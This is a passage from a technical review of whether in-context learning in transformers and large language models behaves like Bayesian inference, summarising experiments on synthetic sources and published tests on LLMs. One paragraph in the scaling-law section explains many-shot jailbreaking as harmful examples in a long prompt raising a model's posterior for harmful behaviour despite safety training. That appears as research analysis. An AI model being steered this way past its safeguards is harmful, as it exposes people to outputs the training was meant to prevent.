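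These losses are large. Assigning equal probability to all 64 tokens would give a loss of 6 bits per token, and a predictor that knew the scrambled source would have a loss of 3.11. Under the wrong assumption, the limiting loss is 5.34, so even unlimited context would recover less than a quarter of the 2.89-bit difference. The two-point prior fails in the same way on a coin of bias 0.6, and the network failed as predicted. The agreement was worse earlier in the context, with a gap of 0.209 bits after 32 tokens for two layers and 0.062 for four.

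In another test, the probabilities for one or both of the product source's two chains changed after 256 tokens, with nothing in the input to mark the change. The Bayes predictor assumes that sources never change, so it keeps averaging old evidence with new. Its forecast is the product of a separate forecast for each chain, so its regret is the sum of the regrets for the two chains. Changing both chains should therefore add exactly twice as much regret as changing one.

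At L = 4 and 1,024 tokens, changing one chain added 0.1725 bits to the network's regret, and changing both added 0.350, close to twice as much (0.345). Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would show the same doubling, so this comparison tests whether the network kept the chains apart. The total regret is a better test of whether the network behaved like the Bayes predictor. With both chains changed, the network's regret was 0.416 bits and the Bayes predictor's was 0.417.

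When a token appears for the first time, the sequence has not yet shown what follows it. In the shared-base source, other contexts still help because they show which tokens are common in all contexts. With L = 1 and 64 tokens of context, the Bayes predictor used 0.799 fewer bits than a predictor that assigns equal probabilities, and an eight-layer network used 0.793 fewer. In the uniform-base source, other contexts don't help, and the network trained on it used less than 0.0005 bits more than equal probabilities would.

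The networks were evidently using more than the frequencies of the tokens so far. At L = 1, a predictor that used only those frequencies would nearly match the Bayes predictor. At L = 8, it was 0.211 bits worse than the Bayes predictor, while one eight-layer network was only 0.012 bits worse, with a standard error of 0.011. These comparisons are less precise than the others because few sequences have a new token at exactly the right place (59 of 256 at L = 1, and 57 at L = 8).

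**When copying helps.** If a token has appeared before, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This is a mistake at L = 0, where the order of the tokens carries no information, but it helps at higher L. Feder and Urbanke trained two four-layer transformers from the same starting weights and on the same sequences, but for one of them they shuffled the tokens after the first in each sequence. That network could learn token frequencies but not which tokens tend to follow which. They measured the benefit of using order as the difference between the two networks' losses on unshuffled sequences. For the Bayes comparison, they computed the forecasts of a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies.

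At L = 3 and 64 tokens, the benefit of considering order was 0.262 bits for the Bayes predictor and 0.263 for the network, with standard errors of about 0.03. At L = 2 and L = 3 the benefit was positive almost from the start. At L = 0 it was negative throughout for both, as it should be when there are no order patterns to find. After 32 tokens, the Bayes predictor lost 0.031 bits by considering order, and the two networks lost about twice as much, 0.067 and 0.061 bits.

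### Where the match breaks down

The network trained on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8 did not always match the Bayes predictor. On a coin with bias 0.4, the Bayes predictor's regret after 256 tosses is 0.151 bits. The network did better, with a regret of 0.130 bits. Feder and Urbanke also tested it on coins that changed from bias 0.2 to bias 0.8 after 128 tosses. At one point its regret was 0.174 bits below the Bayes predictor's, but by the end it was about 0.03 bits above.

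Neither result contradicts the optimality proof, which covers only sources drawn from the prior. The network probably differs from the Bayes predictor in these cases because training didn't penalize the difference. A coin with bias 0.2 practically never gives 40% ones in 256 tosses. The Bayes formula still specifies a forecast for such a sequence, often an extremely confident one, but a network can give a different forecast without affecting its training loss. Training on uniformly distributed biases included every proportion of ones, and the network trained this way stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayes predictor on the same tests.

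This makes the success with scrambled labels more informative, since those sequences also came from outside the training family. It also means that a transformer that matches the Bayes predictor on familiar sequences may not match it on unfamiliar ones.

All of this evidence comes from artificial sources with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. The coin networks and two of the two-layer baselines were each trained only once, which is a concern because the two four-layer runs on the hidden table ended up far apart. The tests on the shared-base source used only one setting for how unequal the tokens' popularity was. Close agreement in loss also does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

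The method also works only when someone can compute the Bayes forecast. If the hidden table had 8 × 8 values instead of 2 × 8, computing the forecast would require summing over about 4 × 10⁷⁹ possibilities.

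## Experiments varying the number of training tasks and training time

In most of the experiments so far, every training sequence came from a freshly drawn source. Suppose instead that a network trains on a fixed list of tasks and sees each many times. The Bayes predictor for this training data gives zero probability to any task not on the list, so, like the two-point predictor with a coin of bias 0.6, it can't learn a new task however many examples the prompt contains. Nor could a network that minimised its training loss perfectly. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that real transformers can learn new tasks if the list is long enough.

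### Regression with a fixed list of tasks

In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, each task was a list w of eight numbers. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each an input x with its answer y = w·x plus noise. Before training, they drew D tasks (D is the task diversity) from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They then trained the model only on those tasks, with new inputs and noise every time.

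They compared the transformer with two Bayes predictors, both of which estimate w from the prompt and apply the estimate to the next input. The first has a prior containing only the D training tasks, and its estimate is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp[ −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ].

Here σ² is the noise variance. A task loses weight when it fits the answers in the prompt badly. The second predictor has the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior, which leads to a standard method called ridge regression:

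ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs and y the answers. This is an ordinary least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero. It takes no notice of the training list and works equally well on new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer closely matched the first predictor, so it did well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it became more like ridge regression. The effect of longer training changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, training on more sequences made the network less like ridge regression, as expected. Above it, more training made the network more like ridge regression, even though the first predictor would have had a lower training loss. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

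Raventós and colleagues found evidence against two simple explanations. One is that the network stored the training tasks too imprecisely to tell them apart. But the network also beat a version of the first predictor that blurs each task into a small cloud of similar tasks, even with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The other is that the small network needed more training, but training it four times as long left its threshold unchanged. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, and making the small network bigger raised it, which suggests that limits on the network help it generalize.

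### An ability that can fade

Below the threshold, the small network first came closer to ridge regression and then moved away from it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports a more dramatic reversal in a classification task. Earlier work had stopped training at 500,000 steps, when in-context learning still looked permanent. With much longer training, it disappeared and the network relied on labels stored in its weights instead, while the training loss kept falling. The network could have kept using in-context learning, because every prompt contained the labelled example it needed.

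This effect, known as transience, also occurs with natural text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tracked how well BERT-style models, which learn by filling in missing words, identified words' parts of speech. Performance on one form of in-context learning fell to chance after fairly few training steps, and performance on another declined over a much longer period. Training on more tasks seems to protect against transience. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rose during training when there were few training tasks and fell steadily when there were many.

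### The same two predictors in three settings

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to explain the effects of task diversity and training time together. They compare networks with two Bayes predictors that differ only in their priors. The memorizing predictor, M, has a prior over only the D training tasks, while the generalizing predictor, G, has a prior over every task that could have been drawn.

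In the simplest of three settings, a sequence consists of balls drawn from an urn with replacement. There are m types of ball, and the network trains on D urns with random proportions. If n of the first C balls were of some type, G gives that type a probability of (n + 1)/(C + m) for the next ball. M averages the training urns' proportions, weighting each urn by its posterior probability given the counts. G and M are the two predictors from the coin example when there are two types of ball and two training urns, whose proportions of 1s are 0.2 and 0.8.

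The second setting is linear regression, where M and G are the two predictors that Raventós and colleagues used. The third is classification. The prompt shows noisy copies of some items with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of them without a label. M ignores the labels in the prompt and recalls the label of the training item that the unlabelled copy most resembles. G copies the label from the most similar item in the prompt. (Strictly, both average over all the candidates, weighted by probability.)

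To place a network h between the two, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far its predictions were from each:

relative distance = ½ · [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)].

The relative distance is 0 if the network matches G and 1 if it matches M. Here d is a symmetric version of KL divergence, or squared error for regression. The experiments used networks trained on 4 to 4,096 tasks and tracked the relative distance during training. In all three settings, networks with few tasks soon behaved like M and networks with many tasks behaved like G. Networks with intermediate numbers of tasks started close to G and drifted towards M.

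### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain these maps by treating training itself as Bayesian inference, this time about which predictor to use. (They borrow the approach from cognitive science, where it is called rational analysis.) The network's forecast is then a blend,

forecast = p · M + (1 − p) · G,

where p is the posterior probability of M given the training data. By Bayes' rule,

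log [p/(1 − p)] = log [P(data | M)/P(data | G)] + log [P(M)/P(G)].

If a predictor has an average loss of L nats per sequence, the log of the probability it gives to N sequences is −N·L. The first term is therefore N·ΔL, where ΔL is the loss of G minus the loss of M. ΔL is positive because M is optimal on the training tasks.

A real network learns less from each sequence than an ideal learner would. To allow for this, Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with γN^(1−α), where N is now the number of training steps. For the second term they assume that networks prefer simple predictors, so that P(Q) is proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), with K(Q) the Kolmogorov complexity of predictor Q. The result is

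log [p/(1 − p)] = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · [K(M)^β − K(G)^β].

Since K can't be computed, they estimate it by compressing the code for each predictor along with any data it needs. M needs a table of all the training tasks, so its estimated K grows with D. G needs no table in the urn and regression experiments.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and the complexity term is 20. After 10,000 steps the log odds are 10 − 20 = −10, so the network behaves almost exactly like G. At 40,000 steps the two terms are equal and p is one half. At 90,000 steps the log odds are +10 and the network behaves like M. p rises quickly around the crossover, from about 0.26 at 36,000 steps to 0.73 at 44,000. More tasks make the table longer, which delays the crossover, perhaps beyond the end of the experiment. The same formula therefore produces both transience and an apparent threshold in task diversity.

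The argument for γN^(1−α) is the weakest step. Wurgaft and colleagues derive it by adding up the excess loss remaining at each point in training, assuming that this loss falls as a power of N. But a network that learns slowly has more excess loss to add up, so by this measure it would gain more evidence than a fast one. It is safer to treat the expression as a plausible guess with adjustable constants. The complexity penalty is also an assumption, whereas for the mixtures of Markov chains that Deora and colleagues studied, a similar penalty followed from Bayes' rule and the known training data.

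### How well three fitted numbers do

Wurgaft and colleagues made 72 maps, varying the network's width, the context length and the dimension of the tasks. For each map they fitted α, β and γ to the network's outputs in 80% of the combinations of D and N, and tested the formula on the other 20%. They describe the match as almost perfect on both the fitted and the held-out combinations. Averaged over the maps, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression and agreed with 92% of their answers in classification, and the rank correlation for urns was 0.97. The calculated p also correlated with the relative distance at 0.98 or higher in every setting, although they had not fitted it to that measure. For many of the maps, choosing the best blend separately for each combination would have taken more than 900 fitted numbers instead of three.

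The fitted β was smaller for wider networks, which also memorized more. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger networks needed more tasks before they generalized.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which memorization takes over:

N* = { ln 2 · [K(M)^β − K(G)^β] / (γΔL) }^(1/(1−α)).

In the example above, doubling the complexity term would move the crossover from 40,000 steps to 160,000. If K(M) grows in proportion to the number of tasks, D, then N* grows roughly as D^(β/(1−α)), and faster still because ΔL shrinks as tasks are added. The fitted values determine whether this growth is faster than linear. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time to memorization would grow faster than linearly, and it did in tests on urns with up to 512 tasks and 10 million training steps. For the two largest numbers of tasks, however, the networks moved towards M more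 slowly than predicted.

The formula also predicts that networks trained with a constant learning rate will fully reach M, but they often stalled before then. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but in one regression experiment it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. In three classification conditions, the compressed codes for M and G were about the same size when there were few tasks, although the networks clearly favored M. The fit was good after Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of G's code by five in those conditions. Adjustments like this one lend some support to critics who say that Bayesian models can fit anything, although it is still hard to fit a whole map with three numbers.

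Wurgaft and colleagues also say they have refuted the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their own regression runs, the network approached both predictors, but M faster than G. Suppose M and G are 10 units apart, and the network's distances from G and M fall from 4 and 9 to 3 and 7.5. The network has moved closer to G, but its relative distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.275. The two groups' observations are therefore compatible. These runs also had 256 and 512 tasks, well below the threshold of even the smaller network in the original study.

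### Four strategies for Markov chains

Two candidates are not always enough. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten states. They needed four strategies to describe the networks' behaviour:

| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which state follows which |
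|---|---|---|
| Retrieve stored chains | Weight each chain by the product of its long-run probabilities for the states seen | Weight each chain by the product of its probabilities for the transitions seen |
| Infer from the context | count(j)/t | (count(i→j) + 1)/(count(i) + 10) |

The bottom row gives the forecast for state j after t states, when the current state is i. The two strategies on the right correspond to M and G. The two on the left are not optimal for the training chains or for new ones, but networks use them at some stages of training. Someone who considered only the Bayes predictors for the two priors would have missed the two strategies on the left.

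A blend of all four algorithms matched the networks' forecasts with a KL divergence of almost zero. Park and colleagues fitted the blend's weights separately for each condition, so it describes the networks' behaviour without predicting it. Performance on new chains improved abruptly at about 64 training chains. With 128 training chains, it improved sharply after about 600 steps and later worsened, while performance on the training chains did not worsen. Park and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms, and that general claims about it may not carry over from one set of conditions to another. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that their formula could include the extra strategies, but they did not test this.

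### A race between parts of the network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the four strategies and looked for what sets the boundaries between them. They found one boundary at about 94 chains. Networks trained on fewer chains went straight to memorizing, while networks trained on more chains generalized first.

At the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, with the same distribution of tasks but different seeds. Some learned to generalize early, and others still had not after 50,000 steps. The formula for p contains only the number of tasks and the training time, so it gives all 64 networks the same blend.

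Gibson and colleagues then slowed learning in the part of the network that generalizes, without changing the architecture or the data, and the boundary roughly doubled. Slowing learning doesn't change the loss or complexity of either predictor, so a trade-off between loss and complexity can't explain the shift unless the fitted constants account for it. They describe a race in which whichever part of the network first becomes useful takes over and holds back the other. In another test, they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, and the boundary rose tenfold.

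They also estimate a second boundary at about 7,000 chains, above which a network of this size would never memorize them. They extrapolated this value from the time to memorization, which appeared to grow without limit as the number of chains approached it. A different method gave about 5,000. If such a boundary exists, generalization can be permanent, as Raventós and colleagues thought, because the network cannot store all the chains.

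### Deriving the change from general to specialised

The formula for p has three fitted constants, and it assumes that networks prefer simple predictors. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) calculate how much data an ideal learner requires, using neither fitted constants nor this assumption. They study the urn setting, with documents in place of sequences of balls and topics in place of urns. Their ideal learner knows how the topics were drawn, but has to learn the D topics themselves from N training documents of T tokens each.

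Before it has read any documents, this learner's forecast is exactly G. As it learns the topics, its forecast approaches M. Its loss above that of M is the information that one more document would give about the topics, the same kind of term as in Jeon and colleagues' decomposition. With V types of token, there are D(V − 1) unknown probabilities, and after N documents the corpus has revealed about ½ ln N nats about each. One more document adds 1/(2N) nats for each, so

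extra loss per token ≈ D(V − 1)/(2NT).

With 512 topics, 32 token types and documents of 128 tokens, reducing this to 0.01 nats takes about 6,200 documents. G is available much sooner. It is a nearly linear rule with about V² parameters, regardless of the number of topics.

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers with different values of D and V. When they plotted the loss against NT/(DV), the curves coincided, and the loss fell at the predicted rate. Performance on new topics improved early and then declined at the same value of NT/(DV). They conclude that transience is inevitable unless something limits the network or its training. They also object to the word "memorizing", because M stores the topics, not the documents, and predicts new documents on those topics well.

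Cagnetta and Christensen found that the data needed to specialise grow only linearly with the number of tasks, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time grows faster than linearly. Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the best network size and training settings, so the difference may be due to less efficient training in Wurgaft and colleagues' earlier experiments.

An ideal Bayesian learner that has to infer the list of tasks, instead of knowing it from the start, should generalize at first. This explains part of the original puzzle, but it can't fully explain the regression results. Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks. An ideal learner would need far fewer to estimate the eight numbers that define each task, so something about the network or its optimiser must have kept it from learning the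 list.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a possible explanation. They applied kernel regression, which combines fixed features of its input without learning new ones, to the same regression problem. This method learns simple polynomial terms before complicated ones. Its predictions first matched the average training task, then came close to ridge regression once it had learned terms of degree three, and finally reached the memorizing solution. Degree three is enough because a rough version of ridge regression multiplies together an example's input, its answer and the new input.

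On this account, a learner that has picked up only the low-degree terms of M behaves approximately like G, so G is not a separate alternative to M. Those terms depend on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, and a predictor based only on these treats the tasks as Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon therefore expected memorization to depend on how far the training tasks depart from a Gaussian distribution, not just on how many there are. They tested this on transformers by removing the tasks' higher-order statistics while keeping the number of tasks the same, and this substantially delayed memorization. A compressed table of the altered tasks would probably be about as long as before, so the complexity estimate that Wurgaft and colleagues use might not reflect the difference. However, the derivation covers only linear regression.

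### Candidates supplied by hand

Wurgaft and colleagues can predict a network's outputs without looking at its parameters, but only after someone has written down the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G. That requires the list of training tasks and the distribution they came from. The experimenter chose both in these experiments, but nobody has either for internet text. The formula only calculates how much weight to give each candidate strategy, so it can't be used to discover one that nobody has proposed.

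## Tests of the Bayesian account on large language models

Nobody knows the prior behind internet text, so researchers can't measure how far a large language model's predictions are from those of a Bayes predictor, as they can for a small transformer. Instead, they check for properties that a Bayes predictor must have whatever its prior, or they fit a Bayesian formula to the model's behaviour and compare it with rival formulas.

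The Bayesian account can mean exactly that a model's forecasts are those of a Bayes predictor under some prior, or approximately that its log loss is close to a Bayes predictor's, even if many forecasts differ a little. One clear violation of the rules of probability refutes the exact claim, while the approximate claim depends on how large the violations are. Most chatbots are also trained further to follow instructions, which does not minimise log loss on ordinary text. The optimality proof doesn't cover that stage, so it gives no reason to expect a chatbot to be Bayesian in every respect.

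### A test that needs no prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the exact claim on data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. A predictor treats such data as exchangeable if it gives every ordering of the same values the same probability. A Bayes predictor for coins does this under any prior, because a coin's bias affects how many 1s are likely, but not their order.

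Suppose an exchangeable predictor has seen n tosses. Swapping the next toss with the one after it changes no sequence's probability, so both must have the same probability of being 1:

P(toss n+1 is 1 | first n tosses) = P(toss n+2 is 1 | first n tosses).

To forecast toss n+2 without having seen toss n+1, the predictor has to average over the two ways toss n+1 could land. The right side is therefore an average of the forecasts it might make one toss later, and

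current forecast = Σ P(next value) × (forecast after seeing that value).

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. When a predictor's forecast is a martingale, the expected change in the forecast is zero.

In the coin example, the two-point prior gave a forecast of 0.68 after 1, 1, 0. Another 1 would raise the forecast to 0.765 and another 0 would lower it to 0.5. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as the current forecast. With the uniform prior, the forecast is 0.6 and would move to 0.667 or 0.5, which also average to 0.6 when weighted this way. The two priors give different forecasts for the next toss but both pass, so the test can be used without knowing the prior.

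Falck and colleagues show why this matters in practice with the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company might ask a language model to generate results for the other 50 many times, and then decide whether to continue the trial. The generated results contain no new evidence. If they still shift the model's forecast on average, the decision depends on how many patients' results the model generated first.

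To run the test, they gave a model a list of values and had it generate many continuations. They then checked whether the average generated value drifted along the continuation, and whether the correlation between two generated values depended on how far apart they were in the sequence. For comparison, they computed the range of results that a reference Bayes predictor would produce. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

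| Data | Values given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear departures in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | Departures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

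Falck and colleagues also estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured how much these estimates varied. For a Bayes predictor, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and closer to the Bayesian rate for Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3. They conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

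The results contradict the exact claim for these models and for predictors that treat the data as exchangeable. But a Bayes predictor for internet text need not treat a string of 0s and 1s that way, because many of the bit strings people write follow a pattern. In the extreme case, a predictor that assigns probability 1 to alternating digits would forecast a 1 now and a 0 next, which fails the test completely but breaks no rule of probability. The hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues aren't exchangeable either.

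Errors also accumulate in generated text. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each value, it has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 values and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short and removed outliers to limit this problem. They also suggest that instruction training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin tests than the larger GPT-3. All of these models are now several generations old.

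### What order effects cost in bits

Transformers receive information about the position of every token, so shuffling the examples in a prompt changes the input and usually the forecast. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out the claim that the models are exactly Bayesian. They argue that, because predictors are scored by log loss, the useful question is how much loss the order effects add.

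Suppose a model reads the same examples in many different orders. Let q be its forecast for one order and q̄ the average over all of them. If B is a Bayes forecast that doesn't depend on order, then

average of D(B‖q) = D(B‖q̄) + J,

where J is never negative. It is the extra loss from using one arbitrary order when the average was available. Suppose B is 0.68 and the model's forecast is 0.60 for one order and 0.76 for the other. The average is exactly 0.68, so D(B‖q̄) is zero, but a single order costs about 0.02 bits. Such a model is Bayesian on average over orderings and not for either one of them.

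Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024. After 256 binary symbols, the gap from a Bayes predictor was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. They mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into the forecasts to prevent extreme losses. Averaging over orders of the symbols reduced the smaller model's gap to about 0.002 bits on a slightly different measure, so order seems to account for most of it. A gap of 0.02 bits is large enough for a model to forecast 0.58 where the Bayes predictor forecasts 0.50.

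After 256 symbols, any sensible predictor will be close to the Bayes predictor, because reporting the observed frequencies is enough. Short prompts are more informative. After four symbols from an alphabet of four, the 7-billion-parameter model's order-averaged forecast was closer to the Bayes predictor's than to the raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. Raw frequencies are a weak baseline, though, because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared. When the baseline added one to each count, as the uniform-prior Bayes predictor does, the difference was below 0.02 bits and its sign varied. The comparison is therefore evidence that the model doesn't simply report raw frequencies, but it can't identify the model's prior.

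On real tasks, the effect of order on the loss varied widely. For multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced the loss by only 0.0023 nats. When the models had to answer from a set of retrieved passages, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. Order effects come largely from position information. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, and small transformers they trained without position information showed no order effect.

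This reply supports the approximate claim on simple data but does not overturn the martingale test result. Chlon and colleagues scored one forecast at a time, with real data in the prompt. When a model generates a continuation, each small error becomes part of the input for the next forecast, so a model can do well on their test and still fail the martingale test.

Generated continuations can also show more than a single forecast. A forecast of 0.5 might come from certainty that a coin is fair or from complete ignorance of its bias. Every long continuation will contain about 50% ones in the first case, while the share of ones will vary greatly between continuations in the second. The distribution of that share across continuations reveals the posterior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses this method, called predictive Monte Carlo, to recover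 the prior and posterior implicit in a network's forecasts.

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method only to small transformers that they trained on urns, regression and Markov chains, so their study is not evidence about large language models. For a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact one. They do not know whether the method would transfer to language models. It requires forecasts that are at least close to exchangeable in the long run, and the martingale test casts doubt on whether language models' forecasts meet this condition.

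### Fitting the learning curve

If in-context learning is Bayesian, the probability of a correct answer should rise with the number of examples along a particular curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive it by applying Bayes' rule repeatedly. After n examples, the probability that the model gives to the next one is

[ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)].

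Here ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the right task, and P⁺ is the probability of an example under that task. ρ⁻ and P⁻ are the same quantities for the alternatives. K allows for a model that extracts more or less evidence from each example than one full Bayesian update would. The derivation treats all examples as identical.

Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.1, an example has probability 0.8 under it and 0.2 otherwise, and K is 1. The formula then gives a probability of 0.26 with no examples, and 0.38, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.78 after one to four. The curve starts slowly, rises steeply once the evidence overcomes the prior, and levels off at 0.8.

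Arora and colleagues compared this formula with three others that have no Bayesian derivation. They first used small transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic text of Xie and colleagues. They then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The table gives the typical error of each formula as a fraction of the average probability:

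| Formula | GINC, fitted to the whole curve | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.160 |

In the synthetic experiments, the Bayesian formula was clearly best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but on the real models most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it, since other formulas fit equally well.

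The Bayesian formula's advantage is that its constants have a meaning. Arora and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, and found that the training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour. With enough harmful examples in the prompt, the posterior still rose to its maximum. This would explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long prompt can undo safety training. However, the explanation depends on the formula being right, which a good fit doesn't establish.

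*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tests a similar model of belief updating on a language model taught to swap the labels in a financial sentiment task. The teaching used both examples and direct changes to the network's activations. Predictions for held-out conditions correlated with the language model's behaviour at 0.96. This close fit is evidence for a smooth trade-off between prior and evidence, but other formulas might also capture that trade-off.

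### Scrambled and flipped labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) seemed to show that models hardly learn from examples at all. Min and colleagues tested six language models of up to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They gave the models 16 examples of a task and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores generally fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. Scores fell further, by 3 to 16 points in most cases, when they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences. With the usual way of prompting, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly convey the kind of input, the set of permitted labels and the format.

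Jeon and colleagues cited this result in support of their account, but a Bayes predictor would not simply ignore random labels. If there are two possible labels and 8 of the 16 examples are labelled wrongly, a source whose labels are 95% correct would produce that sequence with probability 0.95⁸ × 0.05⁸, while a source that tosses a coin would produce it with probability 0.5¹⁶. The evidence therefore favours coin-tossing by about 600,000 to 1. A predictor that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the 95% source would end up almost certain that the labels were random.

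A Bayesian predictor that was nearly certain the labels were random would still give the right top answer. Random labelling favours neither label, so the small remaining probability of the ordinary task would raise the forecast for the correct label barely above one half. A model's probabilities, unlike its accuracy, can therefore show whether it ignored the random labels or inferred that they were random. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) examined the probabilities and found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt. The scrambled-label result is consistent with the Bayesian account but supports it less than it first appeared to.

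Flipped labels are a harder test, because every example is evidence for the opposite rule. If labels are 95% reliable, each flipped example favours the flipped task by 19 to 1. Even if the prior odds against the flipped task were a million to one, five examples would be enough for a Bayes predictor to switch.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that the largest models of the time switched to following flipped labels in the prompt. Their accuracy, scored against the ordinary labels, fell well below 50%, while that of small models changed little. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction training weakened this ability, and that training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

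More recent results on smaller models are mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two all learned flipped labels to some extent, including models with little more than a billion parameters. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped labels on only about 52% of film reviews, which is close to guessing. The paper also emphasises an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate can only be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also found that models had severe difficulty with a flipped yes/no task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Training the weights on the flipped task helped a great deal.

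The set of labels strongly influences the model's predictions even when the labels are nonsense. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that, when the examples had labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to the nonsense words in the prompt.

A model that resists flipped labels may give the flipped task an extremely low prior, or it may be bad at inference. Since nobody knows the prior, these experiments can't distinguish these explanations. They limit what the account can predict but don't refute it. Kossen and colleagues also found that models do not weight all the information in the context equally, which conflicts with a predictor that treats the examples as exchangeable.

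### Learning formal tasks from examples alone

In ordinary classification tasks, a model can rely on what it learned about words in training. To prevent this, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used nine formal tasks with artificial alphabets, such as deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of zeros and checking a route through a maze. Four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, each made 1.89 million predictions with up to 100 examples in the prompt.

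Accuracy rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful people usually supply. With many examples, it hardly mattered whether the instructions made sense or consisted of random words. A Bayes predictor would behave similarly, because the instructions contribute one fixed factor to the posterior odds and every example multiplies the odds again, so the examples eventually dominate.

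However, average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%. Simple methods such as decision trees did better than the average language model on half of the tasks. Accuracy also fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples, especially when the model wrote out its reasoning first. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it.

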